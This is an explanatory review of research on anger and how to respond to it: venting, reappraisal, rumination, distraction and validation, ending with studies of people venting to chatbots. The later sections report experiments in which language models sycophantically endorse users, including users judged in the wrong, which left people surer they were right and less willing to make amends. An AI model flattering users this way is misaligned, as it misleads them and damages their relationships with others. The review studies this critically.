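A few experiments have examined replies to anger in particular, including two reported in *Venting Anger* (Parlamis, 2010). In one, venting to a friend, a therapist or a mediator left people angrier than not venting. The other compared two types of reply. A reinforcing reply attributed the offence to something within the offender's control, such as selfishness. A reinterpreting reply attributed it to outside circumstances.

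When the offender replied, reinforcing replies raised anger and reinterpreting replies lowered it. Neither type of reply changed anger significantly when it came from a third party.

This result counts against the suspicion about chatbots, since a chatbot is always a third party. It suggests that telling Maya "He knew exactly what he was doing" might not make her much angrier, and that suggesting an accident might not calm her down. The difference may be that Tom knows why the names disappeared, while anyone else is guessing. If so, the most useful part of the reappraising reply to Maya is the advice to ask Tom.

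However, the result is not strong evidence that third parties have no effect. *Venting as emotion regulation* (Parlamis, 2012) describes an experiment with the same design in which people recalled being angry instead of becoming angry during the study. Recalled anger is probably milder, which would make any effect harder to detect.

Third parties did make a difference in experiments with text chats. For *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2019), Lee and colleagues had people use an instant messenger to discuss a recent conflict that still upset them. Following a script, an experimenter prompted some people to recount the event, going back over the upsetting details, and others to reconstrue it, or think about it in a new way.

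According to the summary in *Social Sharing of Emotions and Bivalent Emotions* (Ma, 2023), people who recounted the conflict felt significantly worse after the chat than before it. Reconstruing the conflict protected people against this and gave them a greater sense of closure. So reconstruing helped mainly by making the conversation less harmful, and a user who compared their mood before and after might not notice the benefit.

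Ma followed this up with a simulated helper that sent pre-programmed questions, like a very simple chatbot. One of her two studies compared conflicts to upsetting news about COVID-19, and the other compared conflicts that had made people angry to conflicts they regretted. Questions that encouraged people to reinterpret what had happened generally worked better than questions that had them recount it. Perspective-taking was especially effective for anger, while reappraising the event itself tended to work better for regret. Neither study had a group that didn't chat, so they can't show that an angry person is better off chatting than not.

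It is not clear why a third party's reinterpretation failed in Parlamis's experiment but succeeded in these. One possible reason is that her third parties supplied an explanation, whereas Lee and colleagues and Ma used prompts that left people to work one out, and people may more easily accept an explanation they came up with themselves. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and no study has directly compared the two approaches.

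Recounting prompts such as "What happened then?" and "How did that make you feel?" are a concern for chatbots because they are what a good listener is supposed to ask. They also resemble the interviewer's questions in the layoff study.

### When the conversation never moves on

Some friends recount the same problems to each other for months. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for this habit in a 2002 study of friendships among children and adolescents. Those who co-ruminated more tended to have closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The study could not show whether co-rumination came before or after these differences. A 2007 study by Rose and two colleagues followed young people over time and found that co-rumination predicted better friendships in both sexes, but worsening symptoms only in girls.

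*I hear you (not)* connects this to Rimé's model. If listeners only offer comfort, the speaker's view of the event doesn't change, so the emotion keeps returning and the speaker keeps needing to talk. Both people can enjoy the closeness without noticing that the problem is no smaller.

Zech and colleagues' data fit this account. Across eight studies, the more an event still upset people, the more they still talked about it. Being upset could make people talk more, talking could keep them upset, or both. In six of the studies, people's remaining distress was more closely linked to how much they wanted to talk than to how much they did. Zech and colleagues think that social constraints hold people back. Friends get tired of hearing about the same problem, or need to sleep. A chatbot that answers at any hour removes most of those constraints.

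### What a rating can measure

A thumbs-up comes too early to measure recovery, and the film experiment suggests that asking later would not be enough to fix this. Nils and Rimé collected the ratings of benefit two days after the conversation, when the guests had just seen the film again and knew how it affected them. The guests still tended to rate conversations with empathic friends as more beneficial, and reframing had no clear effect on the ratings. This is one experiment with 81 people, and the tendency was not statistically significant, but it fits Zech and Rimé's finding that people who said talking had helped them recovered no better than anyone else.

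The wording of the question seems to matter as much as the timing. The researchers found a benefit from reframing within minutes when they asked how upsetting the film was, but found no clear benefit even after two days when they asked whether the conversation had helped. A company checking whether its chatbot had helped Maya would do better to ask her next week how much the presentation still bothers her than to ask whether she liked the chat.

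Even then, the company could learn little from her answer alone, because most upsets fade. The volunteers who were interviewed about something trivial got over their troubles at the same rate as those who talked openly about them. If Maya feels calmer in a week, she may thank the chatbot whatever it said. To find out whether a reply had made a difference, the company would have to randomly assign different kinds of reply to similar users and compare how upset they were later.

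## Whether reappraisal reduces anger, and when it has costs

Reappraising an event usually makes people less angry about it, but the effect is modest and looks largest when researchers compare reappraisal with brooding. Distraction often works about as well for a while. But someone who talks herself out of her anger about a real wrong may do less to put it right, and a suggestion to see the other side can come across as a rebuke for being angry at all.

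### Where reappraisal acts

Much of the research on this subject uses the process model, which the Stanford psychologist James Gross set out in the late 1990s. In this model, an emotion develops in steps. A person is in a situation, pays attention to part of it, interprets that part, and responds with feelings, bodily changes and behaviour. People can intervene at any step, and Gross sorts their methods into five families.

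Maya could use all five families of strategies on her anger at Tom. She could skip the meetings where he presents (situation selection) or ask him to put her name on the slides (situation modification). She could watch a film to stop thinking about him (distraction, a form of attentional deployment). She could decide that he was careless (reappraisal, a form of cognitive change). Or she could stay furious but smile at him in the corridor. This is suppression, a form of response modulation, which acts on an emotion that has already started.

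Venting also acts at this last step. Venting expresses the anger and suppression hides it, but neither changes what Maya thinks Tom did. So the evidence against venting doesn't support suppressing anger. Gross (1998) had 120 people watch a disgusting film. Some tried to think about it in a way that would make them feel nothing (reappraisal), some tried to behave so that an observer couldn't tell what they felt (suppression), and the rest only watched. Both methods made people show less emotion. But reappraisal reduced the disgust they felt, while suppression increased activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight.

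A listener can prompt reappraisal by asking Maya to consider a different reading of Tom's motives ("Could the names have dropped out when Tom merged the slides?"), to take a more distant viewpoint ("How would a colleague who likes you both describe this?"), or to look for some benefit ("Is there anything useful in it for you?"), such as the lesson that she should present her own forecasts. If Tom admits on Monday that he deleted the names, the innocent explanation is ruled out, but Maya can still take the more distant viewpoint. She can look for a benefit whatever Tom did, though at eleven at night that question may be the most likely to make her end the conversation.

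### How large the effects are

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. It reports each average effect in standard deviations, where a positive number means the emotion changed in the intended direction.

| Instruction | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Take another perspective, such as a neutral observer's | 0.45 |
| Reinterpret the event | 0.36 |
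| Hide the emotion | 0.32 |
| Think about something else | 0.27 |
| Reinterpret the emotion itself, for example by accepting it | 0.23 |
| Suppress the feeling | −0.04 |
| Suppress thoughts of the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrate on the feeling or its causes | −0.26 |

Concentrating on the emotion made things worse, which matters for venting because it is hard to describe a grievance without doing that.

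Hiding an emotion looks surprisingly good in this table because some of the studies measured only what people showed. Penn State's *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, breaks Webb and colleagues' results down by type of measurement. Methods that act on the response had a large effect on behaviour (0.90), no significant effect on feelings, and a small effect in the wrong direction on the body (−0.19). Cognitive change improved feelings (0.45) and behaviour (0.55) but had no significant effect on the body, so someone who reappraises an insult may report feeling calmer while their heart is still racing.

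These averages cover all kinds of emotion. In many of the studies, researchers tell people to think differently in order to feel better and then ask them how they feel, so some participants will give the answer they think the researchers want. *Dealing with feeling* also pools many small experiments, which tend to exaggerate effects.

*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (2021) addresses the problem of size with a much larger trial. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, ran it during the COVID-19 pandemic and analysed data from 21,644 participants in 87 countries and regions. Everyone looked at news photographs about the pandemic. One group practised reinterpreting the situation, for instance by thinking of simple things they could do to protect themselves. Another looked for good that might come of it, such as better-prepared hospitals.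 A third reflected on their thoughts and feelings as they unfolded, and a fourth responded however they liked.

Both kinds of reappraisal reduced negative emotions, and neither was reliably better. The effect was largest for feelings about the photographs people had just practised on (0.39 standard deviations), smaller for general mood straight afterwards (0.31) and smallest for feelings about the pandemic as a whole (0.24). Reflecting on one's feelings did not reduce negative emotions compared with using no particular method, and it made people feel very slightly worse about the photographs.

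The trial shows that a few minutes of written instruction can get people in many countries to reappraise, which is encouraging for anyone who wants software to prompt reappraisal. But nobody in the photographs had wronged the participants. The researchers also measured everything in one session. Participants who had reappraised were more hopeful about how they would feel the following week, but the researchers did not follow up to check whether they were right.

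### Reappraisal against rumination

The best-known experiments on anger are the two in Ray, Wilhelm and Gross (2008), *All in the Mind's Eye?*. Psychologists already knew that bad moods last longer when people ruminate than when they distract themselves, but not whether the harm came from thinking about the event at all or from how people thought about it. Ray and colleagues had everyone think about a recent event that had made them angry, and told some to ruminate and others to reappraise. The two studies had 199 participants, all female students, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who ruminated felt angrier, had more trouble putting the event out of their minds and showed more sympathetic nervous system activity than those who reappraised.

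In *Sequential effects of reappraisal and rumination on anger*, Peuters, Kalokerinos and colleagues (2019) adapted this method to test what happens when people both reappraise and ruminate. They asked 156 Belgian psychology students to recall an unresolved incident in which someone had made them angry. Some students then reappraised for a minute by imagining how a well-meaning outsider would see the incident and what good that person might find in it. Others ruminated for a minute, focusing on their own point of view while the screen showed questions such as "Why were you angry?" Each student then spent a second minute either reappraising or ruminating, and finally looked at a picture of a ball of yarn for 30 seconds. Students rated their anger from 0 to 6 at each stage.

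| Group | After recalling the incident | After the first minute | After the second minute | After the ball of yarn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruminated twice | 2.69 | 2.63 | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Ruminated, then reappraised | 3.05 | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.19 |
| Reappraised, then ruminated | 3.25 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 1.65 |
| Reappraised twice | 3.46 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 1.90 |

A first minute of reappraisal cut anger by almost one point, while a first minute of rumination barely changed it. (The students who reappraised first started out angrier, so part of their fall may be a drift back towards the average.) Reappraisal after a minute of rumination cut anger by only 0.37 points. Peuters and colleagues conclude that the strategy people start with matters most. If the same holds in conversation, a chatbot that spends ten messages asking Maya what else Tom has done, and only then suggests another point of view, may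 have made her anger harder to reduce. This doesn't necessarily count against sympathising first, since a sentence of sympathy is much shorter than a minute of going over the incident.

Looking at the ball of yarn lowered anger by more than half a point in every group, a larger drop than reappraisal produced after rumination. Anger about a remembered event seems to fade quickly once people stop thinking about the event.

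Some evidence suggests that rumination only slows the fading of anger. Offredi, Caselli and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of anger rumination on different scenarios of anger*, had people imagine themselves in infuriating situations and then prompted them to ruminate, reappraise or think about something else. Anger fell in all three conditions, but least with rumination. It may have fallen even with rumination because imagined anger is too weak to last.

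### Reappraisal against distraction

Denson, Moulds and Grisham (2012) compared four writing tasks, two of them about an occasion in the past year when someone had made the participant angry. According to Penn State, one group spent 20 minutes writing about the event objectively and looking for lessons in it. Another analysed its causes and consequences, including "why people acted the way they did". A third group described the layout of the university campus, and the fourth wrote about whatever was on their minds.

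Anger fell in every group except the one that analysed causes. Reappraisal therefore again reduced anger more than rumination did, but no more than describing a campus or writing freely. The free-writing result gives little support for letting people type whatever they like to a chatbot, because in Denson's research, people who can write about anything nearly always write about something other than what angered them. Someone who opens a chatbot to complain about Tom has already decided to write about him.

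A listener who asks Maya "Why do you think he did it?" gives her much the same instructions as the rumination group got. She could arrive at an innocent explanation or spend an hour building a case against Tom. The question encourages reappraisal only if it gets her to consider an explanation she hasn't already settled on.

The difference between reappraisal and distraction may appear later, when people have to deal with the offender again. In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, Fabiansson and Denson (2012) had students give a short speech over a video link about topics like their life goals. A partner, who was really a recording, then told them the speech was boring and a waste of time. The students spent 20 minutes writing either about the experience from a neutral point of view (reappraisal) or about things like the aisles of a supermarket (distraction).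 They then bargained over small sums of money with the partner and with strangers.

Among the 87 students in the analysis, the two groups reported similar anger during the writing. Once the bargaining began, anger rose again in those who had distracted themselves, and they were significantly angrier than those who had reappraised. The students who had reappraised also offered more on average, $3.90 out of $10 compared with $3.41, but they were no more generous to the insulting partner in particular.

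However, Fabiansson and Denson prepared the reappraisal group before the speech, warning them that their partner seemed to be in a bad mood and that they shouldn't take it personally. A user tells a chatbot about Tom only after he has presented the slides. The students also rated all their anger from memory at the end of the experiment. So distraction probably does leave people liable to get angry about a grievance again, but this experiment can't show how well reappraisal works when it starts after the insult.

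### Seeing the event from a distance

Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012) tested a form of reappraisal that people can use just after they become angry. In their experiments, students worked on word puzzles while someone rudely and repeatedly told them to speak up. The researchers then asked two groups of students to replay the scene and examine their feelings. One group replayed it through their own eyes, and the other watched it from a distance, as if it were happening to someone else. The remaining students got no such instructions.

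Healio's *‘Self-distancing’ effective at reducing anger in the moment* (2012) reports that the students who watched from a distance had fewer aggressive thoughts, felt less angry and behaved less aggressively. To measure aggression, the experiment had 86 students in three groups play a version of the noise-blast game from the punching-bag experiment. Unlike many experiments on anger, this one included a group without instructions, so it shows that distancing reduced aggression rather than just raising it less than the alternative did.

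In Ohio State University's *Self-distancing can help people calm aggressive reactions, study finds*, Bushman says that focusing too much on how you feel usually backfires. But the students in the distanced group examined their feelings too. The difference was that they did so from an outside observer's perspective. So a chatbot need not steer Maya away from her anger if it can get her to describe the presentation as someone at the back of the room would have seen it.

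Distancing has a practical advantage over distraction, as the British Psychological Society points out in its account of the study. People often have to keep dealing with whoever provoked them, as Maya will when she sees Tom at work on Monday, and they can't do that while thinking about supermarket aisles.

Across 48 studies of many emotions, self-distancing had a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It may work by changing which parts of the story people dwell on. In *The Effect of Self-Distancing on Adaptive Versus Maladaptive Self-Reflection in Children*, fifth-graders who analysed a recent quarrel from a distance spent less time recounting its most upsetting details. In the text-chat experiments, recounting made people feel worse.

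### A year of arguments

None of these experiments measured anger for longer than a laboratory visit. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel, Slotter and colleagues, 2013) followed 120 married couples from the Chicago area for two years. Every four months, both spouses rated their marriage. In every round but the first, they also summarised their most significant recent disagreement and rated how upset they were about it.

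In the second year, a randomly chosen half of the couples did an extra seven-minute writing exercise three times. They described the disagreement as "a neutral third party who wants the best for all involved" would see it. Then they wrote about what made this viewpoint hard to take during an argument, and how they might manage it over the next four months. Between sessions, the researchers emailed them a reminder.

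Marital quality declined in both groups during the first year. In the second year it levelled off among couples who did the exercise but kept declining among the others. Love, for example, had been falling by about 0.10 points every four months on a seven-point scale, and it stopped falling among couples who did the exercise. These couples also became less angry and distressed about their disagreements than the others. Their reduced distress seemed to explain part of the exercise's effect on the marriage, although one of the statistical links in that explanation narrowly missed significance.

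This comes closer to recovery than anything in the laboratory studies, and the exercise took only 21 minutes in all. But the other couples did no extra writing, so the benefit could have come from thinking more about the marriage and being regularly reminded to behave well. Both spouses also took part, whereas Tom is not going to do the exercise and consider how the slides looked to Maya.

In the exercise's wording, the imagined observer also wishes both people well, and Finkel and colleagues don't know whether a neutral observer would be enough. Stanford SPARQ's *Save Your Marriage One Argument at a Time* recommends the exercise only for couples who are not already in serious trouble.

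### When reappraisal is too hard

People seem to avoid reappraisal when they are most upset. In a 2011 study by Sheppes, Scheibe and colleagues, people saw a series of unpleasant pictures and chose whether to distract themselves from each one or reappraise it. They mostly chose reappraisal for mild pictures and distraction for intense ones. The pattern was the same when people were waiting for weak or strong electric shocks.

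One reason may be that distraction takes less effort. As Peuters and colleagues explain, it stops an emotional event from getting much attention in the first place. Reappraisal requires a person to keep the event in mind and find another way to understand it, which becomes harder as the emotion grows. People don't necessarily choose what would help them most, but reappraisal won't help Maya if she can't manage it at eleven at night. Because anger can return after distraction, it may make sense for her to distract herself tonight and reappraise tomorrow. Nobody appears to have tested that sequence on angry people.

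### When anger is useful

In a 2019 review, the psychologists Brett Ford and Allison Troy divided the drawbacks of reappraisal into two kinds. Some arise when people try it and fail, and others when they succeed but lose an emotion that was useful to them.

Troy's own research illustrates the second kind. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) studied 170 people who had recently gone through a stressful event, and measured how well they could use reappraisal to reduce the sadness caused by a film. Better reappraisers had fewer symptoms of depression if their stress was largely out of their control, but more if they could have done something about it. The researchers did not assign anyone to reappraise, so other differences between people could explain the pattern. But feeling better about a problem plausibly removes some of the pressure to fix it.

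In research published by Ford and colleagues in 2019, Hillary Clinton voters who reappraised Donald Trump's election victory felt less bad about it but also took less political action, such as protesting or volunteering. *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* cites research from Israel and Colombia in which brief training in reappraisal reduced anger at the opposing group in a conflict and increased support for conciliatory policies. People who want peace will see this as a benefit, but people with an unanswered grievance may not.

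People can reappraise a situation without losing the will to act. In the pandemic trial, people's intentions to stay at home or wash their hands did not drop after reappraisal. The researchers had told participants that fear and sadness are sometimes helpful, and had asked them to reduce only the emotions they found unhelpful. In the bargaining experiment, students who had reappraised the insult were less angry but turned down unfair offers about as often as the others, so they apparently still recognized that the offers were unfair.

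Reappraisal can also be wrong. If Tom took the credit on purpose and Maya persuades herself that he was careless, she will feel better and he may do it again. McNulty, O'Mara and Karney (2008) found something like this in two studies that followed newlyweds over several years. Spouses who explained their partner's behaviour charitably had more stable satisfaction when the couple's problems were minor, but steeper declines when the problems were severe, apparently because the problems got worse while the spouses made allowances for each other. None of the anger experiments above checked whether people's new interpretations were true.

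### When reappraisal sounds like dismissal

In most of these experiments, people reappraised because a researcher had asked them to, without a conversation partner. When a listener suggests reappraisal, the angry person also hears an opinion about whether she should be angry. "He probably didn't mean it" can easily sound like "you're overreacting", which invalidates her anger.

Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) tested the effects of invalidation by giving 60 students difficult mental arithmetic and repeatedly asking them how they felt. The experimenter treated some students' frustration as understandable and expressed surprise that the others were upset. The students who got the invalidating replies reported more negative emotion as the task went on, and they had higher heart rates and sweated more. The experimenter never disputed any facts or blamed anyone, so the difference came from how the experimenter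 responded to the students' feelings.

Benitez, Howard and Cheavens ran similar experiments on anger. Students described a time they had felt intensely angry, and the listener either said that anger was a natural reaction or questioned why the event had made them so angry. Describing the event lowered positive mood in both groups, and it recovered only in the students whose anger was validated. Negative mood did not differ clearly between the groups. This fits the Belgian film experiment, where sympathy made people feel less alone but did little for their distress.

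Marigold and colleagues found in 2014 that people with low self-esteem were less receptive than others to friends who tried to reframe a setback positively, and preferred friends who acknowledged that their feelings were appropriate. A chatbot usually can't tell from one message whether someone has low self-esteem, so it has reason to acknowledge the feeling every time.

No experiment reviewed here shows that, to help, a listener must also agree with the angry person's version of events. In the validation studies, the helpful replies were about the person's feelings.

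### Choosing a reply

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned angry people to reappraisal, problem-solving, calming or plain acknowledgement and compared the results over the following week. Listeners therefore have to combine evidence from separate studies, and they can reasonably disagree about how to weigh it.

Reappraisal looks most promising when an important part of what happened is uncertain, the person is calm enough to think about it, and the listener has already acknowledged the feeling. It also suits events that nobody can undo. Maya's situation meets some of these conditions. She doesn't know why her name was missing, but she is shaking and could still get the credit for her forecast.

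When she is about to send the email, the first step is to help her calm down. Slow breathing may help a little, and so may going to bed. A chatbot could suggest that she save the email as a draft and read it again in the morning, which doesn't require either of them to take a view of Tom. If she then wants to think it over, it is safer for the chatbot to ask how someone at the back of the room would have described the presentation than to offer a theory about Tom's motives, which it has no way to check.

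Problem-solving works better than reappraisal when the person can still change the situation, especially when the wrong is clear or keeps happening. Suppose Tom has removed Maya's name from three presentations this year. Another innocent explanation would help him more than her, and she would get more from working out what to show her manager. Even in the original case, asking Tom what happened has an advantage over reinterpreting his behaviour alone, because his answer could give her a true reason to be less angry. If he has no good answer, she'll know she needs to go to the manager.

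Plain acknowledgement is enough when the person has nothing to decide and there is little doubt about what happened. For example, a man whose landlord has kept his deposit, admitted it and moved abroad doesn't need to consider the landlord's point of view on the night he finds out. He may want to in a month, if he is still losing sleep over it.

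## What happens when people vent to a chatbot

People who vent to a chatbot tend to feel better within minutes, and in one experiment they were less angry afterwards than after typing into a blank document. But people who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side felt surer that they had been right, and were less inclined to make up, than people whose chatbot criticised them. Researchers have followed some users for weeks, but haven't measured whether they were still angry about what they had complained about.

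### Ten minutes with Snapchat's chatbot

Hu, Chua and colleagues had 150 university students in Singapore vent twice, a week apart, for *AI as your ally* (2025). The students spent ten minutes typing into a Word document in one session and ten minutes chatting with My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, in the other. Some wrote first and others chatted first. They described a frustrating experience with another person, according to *When No One's Around to Listen*, a summary from the researchers' university, SMU. Dolan (2024) adds in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* that the researchers asked them to treat the chat like texting a friend.

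The students reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chat than after the writing. Sadness and stress did not differ significantly between the two, and the chat did no more than the writing to reduce loneliness or make the students feel supported.

This result counts against the idea that complaining to a chatbot makes people angrier. Every student did both tasks, so the difference can't be due to calmer people being assigned to the chatbot by chance. But My AI was compared only with writing in a Word document, and Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema found that a single session of writing about one's feelings can raise anger. If ten minutes of writing made the students in Singapore angrier, My AI could have left their anger unchanged and still looked better by comparison. A third session in which they sat quietly would have settled this.

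The experiment also didn't compare different kinds of reply, so My AI may have helped by sympathising, or only by making the students stop every so often to read something. The students filled in the questionnaires straight after each session, and Hu told Dolan that the long-term benefits remain unexplored.

In a follow-up, *Emotional support through AI* (2026), Hu, Ho and colleagues randomly assigned 279 people to vent either to a chatbot or to someone they believed was human. A chatbot wrote the replies in both groups, and the researchers lightly edited the "human" ones to make them sound more human. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by similar amounts in both groups. The abstract does not list anger among the improvements.

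The result on loneliness doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. In 2025 Hu and colleagues compared chatting with writing, and both might have helped equally. In 2026 they found that people felt less lonely after venting than before. Everybody in the follow-up vented, so some of that improvement may have come from the passing of time or from relief at finishing the task.

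### Less fear of being judged

Some people may benefit more from telling a chatbot about an upset than from telling a person. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark or a social slight, with 3,341 employed American adults. In three of the studies, people who got support from an AI worried less about being judged than people who got it from a human, and this seemed to improve their well-being. In the other three, people found the AI more empathetic than they had expected and therefore thought its support was more effective.

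The human supporters in these studies were strangers or co-workers who gave support remotely. A close friend might have done better. Raveendhran and Foulk measured everything right after the support and point out that expectations may change as people get used to AI. A chatbot that pleasantly surprises someone today may not do so after a year of daily use.

Feeling safe from judgement has a drawback as well as a benefit for an angry person. Maya might not tell a colleague that she is about to email the whole department, because she expects the colleague to disapprove. If she tells the chatbot instead, its reply may be the only one she gets before she sends the email.

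### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how endorsement affects people in a conflict. They first measured how common endorsement is, and found that eleven language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. These models, which include GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so current rates may differ.

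Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, an earlier version of the same paper, people could take part only if they had been through something very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business. They had eight rounds of conversation with a version of GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it treat their behaviour as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

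Afterwards, people rated how much they had been in the right, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the differences between people who used the approving chatbot and those who used the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

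| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people with the approving chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They rated the replies about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. They also had more trust in its competence and morals. All of these differences were statistically significant.

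The effects on judgement were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives than about a story they have just read. Besides giving ratings, people who imagined a conflict wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

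In one experiment, the researchers also varied the tone of the replies, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Replies that approved of what the person had done caused similar harm whether they were warm and chatty or machine-like. This supports treating validation and endorsement as separate things. A company could make its chatbot colder without reducing this harm, and it may be able to reduce the harm while keeping the chatbot warm.

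People who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than one they thought a person had written, but it swayed them just as much. The approving replies may have had this effect because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Such replies give readers little to help them reappraise the situation.

### How much of this applies to Maya

The live experiment compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. The whole gap between the two groups could have come from the disapproving chatbot changing people's minds, with the approving one leaving people no more convinced they were right than before. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

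People rated the disapproving chatbot's replies only about half a point lower out of 7, even though it was instructed to call their behaviour morally unacceptable. They seem to prefer endorsement, but in this experiment they tolerated a lot of criticism.

The conflicts also differ from Maya's. The researchers chose ones in which the participant's own conduct was open to question, and asked about apologising for it. Maya has done nothing yet and believes that Tom wronged her. If a chatbot persuades her that she is in the right about the slides, it may be correct. Her case would be closer to those in the experiment if she sent the email and later had to decide whether to apologise.

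Most importantly, anger was not one of the experiment's main outcomes, so the results don't show that endorsement keeps people angry. Someone who feels vindicated might calm down because there is nothing left to argue about, or might stay furious that the other person won't admit being wrong. The experiment does show that endorsement can affect what people think they owe each other, which matters whatever it does to their mood.

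A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

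Two explanations could reconcile this with the earlier findings. Endorsement may have little effect by itself, and most of the difference in the live experiment may have come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people. Or a neutral reply may work as a mild endorsement, since an angry person who hears no objection can assume there isn't one. The two experiments also measured different things, and a person can become more convinced of being right without blaming the other person more. Current evidence better supports the claim that criticism makes people more willing to make amends than the claim that endorsement makes them less willing.

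### Three weeks of agreement

People who complain to chatbots often do so repeatedly. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about subjects like relationships, careers and habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that automatic agreement could do harm.

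After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than people who used either of the other two. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more likely to say they would act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

Despite the good moods, people's emotional well-being over the three weeks was no better with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral or challenging one. This is what one would expect if agreement brings relief but not recovery, although the researchers measured how people felt in general, not how they felt about a particular event.

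People with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers' explanation is that friends and relatives seemed less satisfying by comparison, because people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people around them. They were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

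A shorter experiment with 592 people suggests how this might start. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (by 0.26). An angry person who feels she has talked enough may stop going over the grievance, which would protect her from co-rumination. But if she never raises it with a friend, she loses the chance that the friend will ask whether the other person meant it.

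This comparison can't separate the effects of validation and endorsement, because the neutral chatbot offered neither. Ibrahim and colleagues made it neutral by running each reply through the language model a second time to remove validating or affirming language. So people may have felt understood because the sycophantic chatbot agreed with them, or because it was the only one that acknowledged their feelings. If acknowledgement was the cause, a chatbot could drop the endorsement and be just as popular, but it might still make friends seem disappointing.

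In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Other long-term evidence is sparse. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared regular friendly chats with an AI to regular journaling. Most emotional outcomes did not differ between the two groups. Self-esteem fell among people who chatted and rose among those who kept a journal, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and may not replicate.

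### Chatbots that offer reappraisal

Other trials have tested chatbots built to help people reinterpret what happened. The closest to Maya's situation is *Managing Anger* (2026), by Li and Shih. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then discuss it for at least five rounds with an expert in emotion regulation. The expert was always GPT-4o, but half the groups believed they were talking to a human consultant called Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile.

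In every group, the chatbot tried to get people to see the incident differently. Its instructions included the example of a colleague whose personal troubles might explain their behavior. In two of the four groups, it also acknowledged people's feelings in each reply and claimed to share them. People rated their anger from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation, then rated how well it had helped them manage their anger.

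| Believed partner | Replies | Fall in anger | Rated success (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.44 |
| AI | Reappraisal and validation | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human | Reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human | Reappraisal and validation | 1.49 | 4.30 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, adding validation lowered anger by a further 0.26 points, or just under 0.2 standard deviations. It also made the conversation seem more successful and did not make the chatbot seem less objective. These results fit the advice to acknowledge the feeling before suggesting another view.

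Across the four groups, anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10, which is still about the middle of the scale. We can't tell how much of this fall came from reappraisal, because everyone got it. No group only vented or did something else for the same length of time. People also gave their first rating just after writing at least 80 words about the incident, and some of the anger this stirred up would have faded anyway. They gave the second rating immediately after a conversation with a supposed expert in calming people down, when reporting no change would have been a little awkward.

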